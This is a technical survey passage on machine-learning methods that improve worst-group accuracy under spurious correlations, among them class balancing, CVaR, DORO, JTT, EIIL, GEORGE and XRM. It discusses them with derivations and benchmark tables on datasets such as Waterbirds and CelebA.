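Class balancing gives every class the same influence on training, however many examples it has. Resampling draws examples of rare classes more often, so that each batch contains equal numbers from every class on average. (Idrissi and colleagues call this reweighting.) Reweighting in the stricter sense draws ordinary batches but multiplies each loss by a factor inversely proportional to the size of the example's class. In expectation, both minimize

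$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $n_c$ the number of training examples in class $c$. Subsampling discards examples from the larger classes until every class is the size of the smallest.

Class balancing helps most when the worst group belongs to a rare class. In CelebA, for example, the worst group is blond men, and 15% of the training images show blond people. Balancing gives each blond image 5.7 times the weight of a non-blond image. If an image gave no evidence of hair color, an ideal classifier would then assign "blond" a probability of 50% instead of 15%.

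The table shows each group's share of the training data before and after balancing.

| Dataset | Group | Original share | Share after class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 14.1% | 47.1% |
| CelebA | Men, not blond | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 44.0% | 25.9% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 47.5% |
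| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 47.5% |

In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, with no group labels for training or model selection, class resampling raised WGA on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1%. On Waterbirds, WGA went from 69.1% to 70.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The two minority groups in Waterbirds belong to different classes, so balancing doubles the weight of waterbirds on land but cuts the weight of landbirds on water by a third. Together they still make up 5% of the data, so a rule based only on the background remains 95% accurate. In CelebA, balancing corrects for the rarity of blond hair but leaves the shortcut in place, since 94% of the blond people are still women.

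The three classes in MultiNLI are almost equal in size, so balancing them should have little effect. Yang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% with ERM, 66.8% with class resampling and 64.2% with class reweighting. Differences of two points between these baselines may therefore be due to chance.

Class resampling has had mixed results on CivilComments, where 11% of comments are toxic. Idrissi and colleagues found that it raised WGA from 61.3% to 67.5%, while Yang and colleagues found that it lowered WGA from 63.2% to 61.0%. The choice of settings may explain the disagreement, because WGA varied by almost 16 points across the five best combinations that Idrissi and colleagues tried. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, a milder correction that weights each class by the inverse square root of its size gave a WGA of 68.6%. Full balancing may cause classifiers to label too many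 harmless comments as toxic.

Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling, which averaged 69.6% WGA over their four datasets, compared with 73.5% for ERM and 76.2% for class resampling. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds at random until they match the 1,113 waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On CivilComments, subsampling discards 87% of the non-toxic comments, and WGA fell to 51.2%. Some of the gap with ERM is probably noise, because subsampling scored 2.7 points below ERM on MultiNLI even though it removes only 309 of the 206,175 sentence pairs.

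Resampling does not permanently discard examples. One epoch of class-balanced draws on CelebA covers about 44% of images without blond hair and 97% of images with it, and later epochs cover most of the rest. Idrissi and colleagues point out that resampling with early stopping therefore resembles subsampling.

### Why discarding data can help

Discarding data to balance the groups works much better than discarding it to balance the classes, but it requires group labels. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, group subsampling averaged 78.8% worst-group accuracy. It also depended little on regularization, losing only 1.5 points without early stopping or a strong penalty, while group resampling lost 12.

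Throwing away training data can improve worst-group error, even though in standard learning theory a larger training set rules out more bad classifiers. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explain this for max-margin classifiers by looking at the most extreme training examples.

If each example is described by one number, and two classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and centres at −4 and +4, the best threshold for worst-class error is zero. The max-margin threshold lies halfway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class. If the lower class has 10,000 examples and the upper class has only 100, the highest example of the lower class will typically lie about 3.9 above its centre, and the lowest example of the upper class about 2.5 below its centre. The threshold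 then moves about 0.7 towards the rare class, which makes the error on that class roughly 14 times as high as with a threshold of zero. Reducing the larger class to 100 examples makes the two extremes equally far from their centres on average, which brings the threshold back to around zero.

The argument depends on the tails of the distribution. Values drawn uniformly from a fixed interval cannot fall outside it, so the most extreme values among 10,000 examples are barely further out than those among 100, and discarding data does not help.

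Group imbalance changes the direction of the decision boundary instead of shifting it. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if the extremes of the majority groups extend far enough beyond those of the minority groups, the max-margin classifier converges to the classifier that would be ideal without the minority groups, and that classifier uses the shortcut.

The idea was tested by training networks on all the data and then refitting only the final layer on a subset with equal-sized groups (last-layer retraining, discussed below). Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when the features were first reduced to the four directions with the most variation, where the theory applies best. The only evidence that the features were long-tailed was visual.

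These results support discarding data by group but are less informative about class subsampling, because the theorem on classes assumes that both classes have the same shape and contain no hidden groups. When a class does contain a small group, randomly discarding examples from the class can remove most of that group.

### Training on the highest losses

Worst-case losses emphasize the training examples with the highest loss, without using class sizes or group labels. The best-known one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At level $\alpha$, it is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples.

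To derive it, suppose an opponent may reweight the $n$ training examples to make the average loss as high as possible, but may give no example more than $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary weight of $1/n$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_q\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i=1.$$

The opponent does best by giving the maximum weight to the example with the highest loss, then to the next highest, until the weights sum to 1. If $\alpha n$ is a whole number, the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses get equal weight, so the result is their mean loss.

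For example, suppose ten examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. Their average is 0.8. At $\alpha=0.3$, CVaR is the mean of the highest three, which is 2.0. Any hidden group of three or more examples has a mean loss of at most 2.0, because its mean can't be higher than that of the worst three. A group of two can have a mean loss above 2.0, since the two highest losses average 2.45.

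The same reasoning gives the general bound. A group with share $\pi_g$ of the data has mean loss $L_g$, which puts weight $1/(\pi_g n)$ on each member and zero on everything else. If $\pi_g\ge\alpha$, these weights satisfy the opponent's constraints, and therefore

$$L_g\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

Minimizing CVaR limits the training loss of every sufficiently large group, including groups no one has thought of. In practice, the algorithm sorts the losses in each batch and updates the network using only the highest ones.

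*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applied a closely related loss to systems retrained on their own users' data. This worst-case loss squares the excess of large losses over a threshold, whereas CVaR counts the excess in proportion, so it gives large losses extra weight. If a system works badly for a minority, some of its members leave, so the next training set contains fewer of them and the next model serves them even worse. In one simulation, two groups began with equal size and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds of ERM one of them had almost disappeared from the data. Training with the worst-case loss kept accuracy at about 80%.

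They also collected feedback from 1,000 assignments in a text-autocomplete task, where participants copied tweets in African-American or Standard American English. In simulations based on this feedback, the proportion of minority-dialect users who stayed rose from 70% to 85%.

### Why the guarantee is weak

The bound concerns training loss, which a large network can reduce to almost zero. CVaR is at most $1/\alpha$ times the average loss, so it also approaches zero. The bound then holds for every group but gives no information about errors on new examples. Group DRO has the same problem on large networks.

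Minimizing a loss is also only an indirect way to raise accuracy. Suppose the loss is 1 for each misclassified example and 0 for every other example. If the error rate $e$ is below $\alpha$, CVaR equals $e/\alpha$, so minimizing it is the same as minimizing the average error. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their bound can be loose for this kind of loss, because the worst-case distribution may consist only of misclassified examples. The bound becomes tighter when losses differ much more between groups than within them.

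The highest-loss examples also change during training. As the network improves on some, others take their place, so a minority group may receive extra weight at one step and none at the next. Just Train Twice, by contrast, selects the examples that an early model misclassifies and keeps the same set throughout. Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice had substantially higher worst-group accuracy than CVaR on the datasets they tested.

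Mislabelled examples are a further difficulty, because a good classifier should have a high loss on them. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and the loss of Hashimoto and colleagues were erratic and less accurate than ERM. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest ERM loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, both worst-case losses performed well and were stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made them much worse again but barely affected ERM.

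Choosing $\alpha$ involves a compromise too. To cover waterbirds on land, it must be no more than 1.2%, which is less than one image in a batch of 64. Zhai and colleagues got the best results for CVaR on CelebA with $\alpha=0.1$, although the smallest group there had a share of about 0.008. When a group is smaller than $\alpha$, the bound weakens to

$$L_g\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi_g}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha,$$

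which in this case is more than 12 times as loose. The settings that worked best thus gave up most of the theoretical protection.

### Keeping outliers from dominating

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, discards the small fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies the worst-case loss to the rest. In the example with ten losses, it would drop the loss of 2.9 and could then average the next three, giving 1.27 instead of 2.0. On CelebA, with 16 overlapping groups, WGA was 53.9% for ERM, 66.4% for CVaR and 72.2% for CVaR with DORO. On CivilComments, the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%. All these results are for models selected using group labels.

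DORO filters examples by loss alone, so it cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled minority examples. The best $\varepsilon$ on CelebA was 0.5%. At 1%, the filter could discard every blond man if their losses were the highest. *DORO* proves guarantees for an ideal minimizer of its objective, but *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the practical algorithm has no proof of convergence. DORO's filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

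Another approach is to prevent isolated examples from receiving large weights. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a second model, the adversary, alongside the classifier. The adversary computes a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 from each example's input and label, and the example's weight is

$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

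The classifier minimizes the weighted loss while the adversary maximizes it. The adversary is a simple model, linear in these experiments, so it can raise the weight of a whole region of the data but cannot easily raise the weight of a single mislabelled example. The method therefore works only if the input and label contain some information about the hidden groups.

Lahoti and colleagues tested adversarial reweighting on three tabular datasets, with no group labels for training or tuning. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Compared with empirical risk minimization (ERM), adversarial reweighting raised the lowest group AUC from 0.867 to 0.881 on Adult (income prediction) and from 0.790 to 0.798 on LSAC (law school admission), but lowered it from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues scored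 below ERM on all three datasets when tuned as its paper recommends. Random label errors reduced the performance of adversarial reweighting.

Some of the improvement on Adult may come from class balancing. Only 23% of its examples are positive, and the adversary gave high weights to all the positive examples, including those the classifier already got right. The main comparison has no baseline that only balances the classes.

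### Results without group labels

The table compares WGA when neither the training set nor the validation set has group labels. The last two rows come from Gourabathina and colleagues and the others from Yang and colleagues. Both teams selected models by worst-class accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | Class resampling | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.6% | 74.1% | 60.2% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 74.3% | 50.2% |
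| MIMICNotes | 80.4% | 82.6% | 65.6% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 61.0% | 62.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 66.8% | 48.2% |
| GRACE | 93.3% | 86.1% | 88.7% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 45.6% | 38.3% |

Across the 12 datasets of Yang and colleagues, ERM averages 59.9%, class resampling 64.3% and CVaR 57.8%. CVaR's gain on Waterbirds fits the theory, since a strong shortcut should give the minority images the highest losses. On MultiNLI, the shortcut affects few sentence pairs, so most of the high-loss examples are probably difficult or ambiguous for other reasons.

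The clinical results from 2026 show that class resampling is not always a safe default, but the size of the drop on MIMIC-IV should be interpreted with caution. Five methods, including ERM, had a WGA of exactly 72.1% there with no variation between runs, so they probably made nearly identical predictions on the worst group, perhaps always the common class. If so, resampling may have lost accuracy partly by predicting the rare class more often.

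Much of CVaR's deficit comes from model selection. When Gourabathina and colleagues selected CVaR's settings by WGA on fully annotated validation data, it reached 63.0% on MultiNLI and 76.2% on MIMIC-IV, above ERM's 72.1%.

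## Finding minority examples from a model's own errors

Class balancing and worst-case losses change how much each example counts without identifying its group. Other methods try to find the minority examples first. A classifier that relies on the background will get most waterbirds on land wrong and most waterbirds on water right, so its mistakes give a rough list of minority images.

The quality of the list depends on how closely the classifier follows the shortcut, as Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, show with Bayes' theorem. Suppose the shortcut gives the right label for a proportion $\rho$ of the training examples, and the classifier departs from the shortcut in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. It then errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the majority examples and $1-\varepsilon$ of the minority examples, so the minority's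 share of all errors is

$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.95$, as in Waterbirds, the precision of the list, which is the proportion of flagged examples that belong to the minority, is 100% for a classifier that always follows the background, 72% for $\varepsilon=0.02$ and 32% for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Precision drops quickly because there are 19 majority images for every minority image, so even a low error rate on the majority produces many errors. Recall, the proportion of minority examples that the list contains, is $1-\varepsilon$.

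A model's training errors can't be used to find minority examples if the model has trained long enough to memorize them. The classifiers in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) often reached perfect accuracy on the minority examples in their training data, leaving no minority errors to collect. Detection methods differ mainly in how they avoid this problem.

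### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, stops training before the network has memorized the exceptions:

1. Train a first network with ERM for $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the error set $E$, all the training examples that this network misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains every example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on the new set with ERM.

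The second network therefore minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i),$$

which is ordinary training if $\lambda=1$. The stopping point matters a great deal. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high for values from 40 to 60 and fell on either side. They chose $T$ and $\lambda$ with annotated validation data, without which JTT loses most of its gain.

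On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land (49 of 56), but these made up only 19.1% of its about 257 images. Liu and colleagues' enrichment figures for each group imply that the rest were roughly 136 waterbirds on water, 68 landbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. More than half of the error set thus came from a majority group, waterbirds on water. An early network misses many of these too because waterbirds are the rarer class.

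When Liu and colleagues removed the apparent false alarms, the waterbirds on water, from the error set, WGA fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, presumably because the extra weight on these images had also helped balance the classes. Replacing each image in the error set with a random image from the same group lowered WGA by only 0.7 points. The mix of groups in the error set therefore seems to matter much more than which images it contains from each group.

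Recall of the worst group was also high on CelebA (94.7%) and CivilComments (96.9%), but precision was 9.4% and 7.8%. On MultiNLI, the error set contained 67.1% of the worst group, with a precision of 2.2%, only about twice the group's share of the training data.

Keeping the error set fixed is also important. Liu and colleagues tested a variant that periodically replaced it with the second network's current errors. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they replaced it every 50 epochs, but 77.1% when they replaced it every 10. With frequent updates, JTT has the same weakness as CVaR, whose highest-loss examples keep changing.

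Learning from Failure, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, trains the two networks at the same time. The first network is deliberately biased. Its loss is $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label and $q$ is between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so training concentrates on the examples that the network already finds easy. The second network weights each example by

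$$\frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B+\log p_D},$$

where $p_B$ and $p_D$ are the probabilities that the biased and the second network assign to the correct label. If these are 0.05 and 0.5, as they might be for a waterbird on land, the weight is 0.81. For a majority image with 0.99 and 0.9, it is 0.09. Learning from Failure reached 78.0% on Waterbirds, against 86.7% for JTT.

Garg and colleagues use a classifier's training errors to create new labels. Their neural classification tree begins with one output node per class. After a round of training, each node splits into an easy child, for the training examples the network classified correctly, and a hard child for the rest. The network then trains again with these new nodes as its labels. For a new image, the highest-scoring node gives the class and indicates whether the image resembles the easy or the hard examples of that class.

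On Waterbirds, the hard nodes received 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land, while the easy nodes kept about 90% of each majority group. Garg and colleagues note that the method depends on simplicity bias. If the minority's features are easy to learn, sorting by errors does not isolate the minority.

### Splitting the data where a feature stops predicting

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), look for a split of the training data instead of a list of errors. They divide the data into two environments, subsets between which the relation between the shortcut and the label differs. A representation $\Phi(x)$, meaning the features that a network computes from an input, is invariant if it predicts the label equally well in both:

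$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]\quad\text{for every value } h.$$

Suppose one environment contains all the birds on their usual background and the other contains the exceptions. A representation of the bird satisfies the condition, but a representation of the background violates it as badly as possible, because a water background indicates a waterbird in the first environment and a landbird in the second.

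EIIL has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and keep it fixed.
2. Find the split that most violates the condition for this model.
3. Train a new network on the two inferred environments, using Group DRO or another method that needs environment labels.

For the second step, Creager and colleagues borrow a penalty from invariant risk minimization (IRM), an earlier method for data with known environments. They multiply the reference model's outputs by a number $w$ and compute how fast the loss in each environment changes with $w$ at $w=1$. Each example has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and gradient ascent adjusts these probabilities to maximize

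$$\left\lVert\nabla_{w}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(e)\,\ell(w\,\Phi(x_i),y_i)\right\rVert_{w=1}.$$

Here $\Phi(x_i)$ is the reference model's output. An example shows why this separates the groups. Suppose a classifier uses only the background, is right on 95% of the images, and is always 95% confident. Its margin is $\log 19=2.94$ on majority images and $-2.94$ on minority images. A small increase in $w$ lowers the loss of each majority image at a rate of 0.147 and raises the loss of each minority image at a rate of 2.80. Over the whole dataset these effects cancel, because $0.95\times0.147=0.05\times2.80$. They don't cancel if the majority images are in one environment and the minority images are in the other, so the gradient in each environment is as large as it can be.

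Creager and colleagues prove the general result for two environments and binary features. If the reference model uses only the shortcut, the split that most violates the condition puts the examples whose label agrees with the shortcut in one environment and the rest in the other. On Waterbirds, EIIL placed most of the images from both minority groups in the same environment. Partly trained reference models worked better there, probably because models rely more on the background early in training.

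For the much larger CivilComments dataset, Creager and colleagues used a faster procedure. They sorted the comments into bins by the reference model's confidence, then put the toxic comments in each bin into one environment and the non-toxic comments into the other. This split matched the one between the reference model's correct and incorrect predictions, so EIIL and JTT divide the data the same way here.

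How well EIIL works depends on which feature the reference model uses. Creager and colleagues tested this on ColorMNIST (CMNIST), a set of coloured handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, and colour is the shortcut. Colour agreed with the label in 85% of the training images on average. Random errors in the labels determined how well a digit's shape predicted its label.

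With 25% of the labels flipped, colour was the better predictor and ERM learned it. EIIL followed by IRM reached 68.4%, out of a possible 75%, on test data in which the colour correlation was reversed. IRM with the dataset's own environments reached 65.5%. With fewer than 10% of the labels flipped, shape was the better predictor, so ERM learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level when its reference model was built by hand to use only colour. EIIL therefore discourages reliance on whatever feature the reference model has learned, even when that is the core feature.

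### Clustering within each class

A minority group leaves traces in a network's features as well as in its errors, and *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) starts from the features. If two groups within a class had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both, since its prediction depends only on those features. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the groups' feature distributions differ, and a larger gap implies that the groups are easier to separate.

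Their method, GEORGE, works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM on the class labels.
2. Record the activations of its second-to-last layer for every training image and reduce them to a few dimensions with UMAP, a technique that keeps neighbouring points close together.
3. Cluster the images of each class separately.
4. Train a new network by Group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

Standard clustering methods such as $k$-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and small clusters are the ones most likely to be minority groups. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and discards the unconvincing ones. It makes these choices using the silhouette score. For a point whose mean distance is $a$ to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ to those of the nearest other cluster, the score is

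$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is close to 1 if the clusters are compact and far apart. No step uses group labels. To choose the stopping point, Sohoni and colleagues substituted accuracy on the worst cluster for WGA.

In every run on Waterbirds, GEORGE produced a cluster that contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, with a precision of at least 19%. For landbirds on water, the figures were 93% and 33%. The clusters also revealed a group that nobody had annotated in a set of skin-lesion photographs. Many benign lesions in this set appear next to a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE also split the benign lesions without a patch. In one cluster, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in every other cluster.

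The choice of features had a large effect on the CelebA results. With the ERM network's own features, the cluster that best matched blond men had a precision of only 14%, and the final WGA was 53.7%. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a network pretrained on a large image collection, precision rose to 93% and WGA to 87.3%. But the pretrained features gave worse results on the other datasets, and GEORGE has no automatic way to choose between the two.

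Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use a simpler geometric test. They compute the average feature vector of each class and assign an example to the minority if it lies closer to the average of another class than to its own. Their analysis covers two classes with a core feature of size 1 and a shortcut of size $B$ that matches the label in a proportion $\rho$ of the examples. The test separates the two groups exactly if

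$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1.$$

A shortcut 5% larger than the core feature is enough at $\rho=0.95$, but it has to be 41% larger at $\rho=0.75$. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work with weaker shortcuts.

### Cross-Risk Minimization

Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), by Pezeshki and colleagues, trains two networks on random halves of the data. It judges each example at least partly with the network that did not train on it, so it does not need early stopping. Network A may memorize a waterbird on land, but network B has not trained on that image, so B's prediction is more likely to follow the background.

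Holding out examples is not enough on its own. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ERM had a WGA of about 62% on Waterbirds, so two ordinary networks would classify roughly half of the minority images correctly and leave them among the majority. XRM therefore makes the networks more biased by changing their training labels:

1. Assign each training example at random to network A or network B.
2. Train each network on its own half with a class-balanced loss.
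3. At every step, also predict each example with the network that does not train on it. Let $p$ be the probability of the predicted class.
4. With $C$ classes, replace the example's current label by that predicted class with probability

$$\left(p-\frac1C\right)\frac{C}{C-1}.$$

5. Continue until training converges.

With two classes, the probability in step 4 is $2p-1$. It is zero for a prediction of 50%, which prevents random changes at the start, and 0.9 for a prediction of 95%. If the prediction agrees with the current label, nothing changes.

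Suppose B's half contains an image of a waterbird on land, and network A predicts "landbird" for it with 95% confidence. The label will probably flip to "landbird", and B will then train on an image that supports the shortcut it used to contradict. B comes to rely more on the background and makes more confident mistakes on A's half, which flips more of A's labels. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. On Waterbirds, almost all the flips occurred in the two minority groups, and the number of flipped labels levelled off as training continued. The researchers also tested XRM without holding out examples and without flipping labels, and found that both steps were essential.

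After training, a cross-mistake formula assigns every example to an environment:

$$e(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\big[f^A(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ f^B(x)\neq y\big].$$

An example belongs to environment 1 if at least one network's prediction differs from the example's original label, and to environment 0 otherwise. This rule works for both the training and validation sets because one of the networks was not trained on any given training example, and neither was trained on the validation examples. On Waterbirds, combining the environments with the class labels gives four inferred groups. Group DRO performed about as well with these groups as with the human annotations.

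XRM also has its own rule for choosing hyperparameters, which needs no group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues run XRM with several settings, discard those in which the networks misclassify a whole class, and keep the pair of networks with the most flipped labels (labels that differ from the originals) at the last step. On Waterbirds, settings with more flipped labels also tended to give a higher WGA in the final network. XRM takes about as long as one run of ERM.

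Labelling errors can also cause a high flip count. Like XRM, CrossSplit, a method for noisy labels, trains two networks on separate halves of the data, but it treats confident mistakes on held-out examples as a sign that the labels are wrong. XRM cannot distinguish a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird from a correctly labelled waterbird on land, because the networks would confidently classify both as landbirds.

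Pezeshki and colleagues also applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with no group annotations. Correctly classified planes tended to appear in blue skies, and correctly classified deer in green landscapes. The misclassified images were less typical, which suggests that the networks used background colour as a shortcut for these classes.

### Blurring the inputs of a converged model

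A fully trained network may classify every training image correctly but still rely on fragile details for some of them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses this fragility to find minority examples. Many majority images fit a shared rule, such as that a water background means a waterbird, but the network has to memorize the exceptions individually. Perturbing the input should therefore change its predictions more often for the exceptions.

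The procedure takes two predictions for each training image, one for the original and one for a blurred copy, and flags the image if the predicted class changes:

$$s_i=\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max f(T(x_i))\neq\arg\max f(x_i)\big].$$

Here $T$ is a Gaussian blur with a width of 21 pixels, roughly a tenth of the image. The method requires choosing the type and strength of the disturbance, but not a stopping point or a threshold on a continuous score.

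On Waterbirds, the blur changed the prediction for 462 of the 4,795 training images. The group counts below follow from the flag rates Kumar reports.

| Group | Images | Flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 256 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 130 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 39 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 37 | 3.5% |

The two minority groups account for 169 of the 462 flagged images, so precision is $169/462=36.6\%$. The groups contain 240 images in total, so recall is $169/240=70.4\%$. Flagging images at random would give a precision of 5%. The test flags minority images at about 11 times the rate of majority images, but most of the flagged images still belong to the majority because there are 19 times as many majority images.

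Kumar then trained a new network, sampling equally from four inferred groups, the flagged and unflagged images of each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when sampling from the true groups.

Kumar argues that missed minority images do more harm than false alarms, and the sampling weights show why. A flagged waterbird on land is one of 76 images that share a quarter of all draws, so the second network trains on it about 16 times as often as in ordinary training. A missed one is among 1,037 images that share another quarter, so it gets almost no extra weight. Missed landbirds on water are drawn only about a third as often as in ordinary training. A false alarm gives extra weight to a correctly labeled majority image, but the network can usually fit that image easily, so the image contributes little to the gradient.

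False alarms still do harm when there are many of them. With the flags above, minority images make up about 22% of the draws in the second round, up from 5% but well short of the 50% that the true groups would give. Flagging every image would give perfect recall but leave the proportion of minority images unchanged. The harm also depends on how the second stage works. Group DRO uses each group's average loss, and easy majority images can lower that average enough to hide a high loss on the minority. This may explain GEORGE's results on CelebA, where the pretrained features lowered recall from 88% to 68% but raised precision so much that WGA improved by more than 30 points.

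The next table compares three detection methods on Waterbirds. Precision here counts only flagged images of the same class, so random flagging would score about 5%.

| Method | Waterbirds on land: recall | Precision | Landbirds on water: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, early errors | 88% | 26% | 37% | 95% |
| GEORGE, best-matching cluster | at least 91% | at least 19% | at least 93% | at least 33% |
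| Blur test | 70% | 51% | 71% | 34% |

These figures are not enough to rank the methods. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT with group labels, and Sohoni and colleagues used group labels afterward to identify the matching clusters. Kumar used one dataset and one random seed, and did not compare the method with others under the same conditions or test other blur widths.

The blur test may also suit Waterbirds particularly well, because blurring removes fine detail such as the shape of a bill but leaves coarse structure and colour, so the background remains visible. If the shortcut were a fine detail, such as a small metal token in an X-ray, blurring could remove it and flip the predictions for majority images instead.

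Any method that gives each example a single score would probably miss some minority images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* derives how each example's margin changes early in training in a simplified model. Margin growth always slows for majority examples, but it speeds up for a minority example only if the shortcut is strong enough relative to the core feature in that example. A landbird with clear markings in front of a faint patch of water can therefore look like a majority example, because one score cannot separate the strength of the bird's features from the strength of the background.

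### Why pooled data cannot identify the shortcut

All these methods can find examples on which two predictive features disagree, but deciding which feature is the shortcut requires something more. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with coloured digits. Suppose that the digit's shape and colour match the label in the following proportions of the training images.

| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
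|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape does not match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Shape matches the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. Pooling images from two equally large environments could produce exactly the table above in two ways. Shape could be the core feature, matching the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or colour could be the core feature, matching the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

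An algorithm that receives only the pooled images and labels must treat the two cases identically, so it will be wrong in at least one of them. Environment labels make it easy to identify the feature whose relation to the label stays constant across environments. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the shortcut is related to the label, some other process with a different set of core features generates the same pooled data.

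They confirmed the problem on two datasets: CMNIST, where shape is the core feature, and MCOLOR, where colour is. EIIL reached 67.2% test accuracy on CMNIST but only 17.8% on MCOLOR, where it discarded the feature it should have kept. ERM showed the opposite pattern, with 14.5% on CMNIST and 80.1% on MCOLOR. IRM, which had the true environment labels, reached 66.4% and 84.7%.

Additional information about each example can resolve the ambiguity. Lin and colleagues propose inferring the environments from variables that are often already available, such as the time or place an image was taken. This works only if the relation between the shortcut and the label changes with those variables.

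Even true environment labels may not be enough if the environments are too similar. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies data with $d$ feature dimensions, $k$ of which are core features. Its main sufficient condition for recovering the core features requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, because each additional environment can expose at most one new direction in which the shortcut varies. EIIL and XRM infer two environments, which would meet this condition only for a shortcut with a single dimension. Fewer environments than the condition requires can be enough if the shortcut has a simpler structure.

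Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on four versions of the coloured digits. The versions differ in whether shape or colour is the core feature, and in which of the two better predicts the label in the training data. Colour is easier to learn than shape. The table gives accuracy on test data in which the shortcut's correlation with the label is reversed. XRM's figures include a second stage with Group DRO.

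| Dataset | Core feature | Shape matches label in training | Colour matches label in training | ERM | XRM | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Shape | 75% | 85% | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 75% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| InverseCMNIST | Shape | 85% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| InverseMCOLOR | Colour | 85% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

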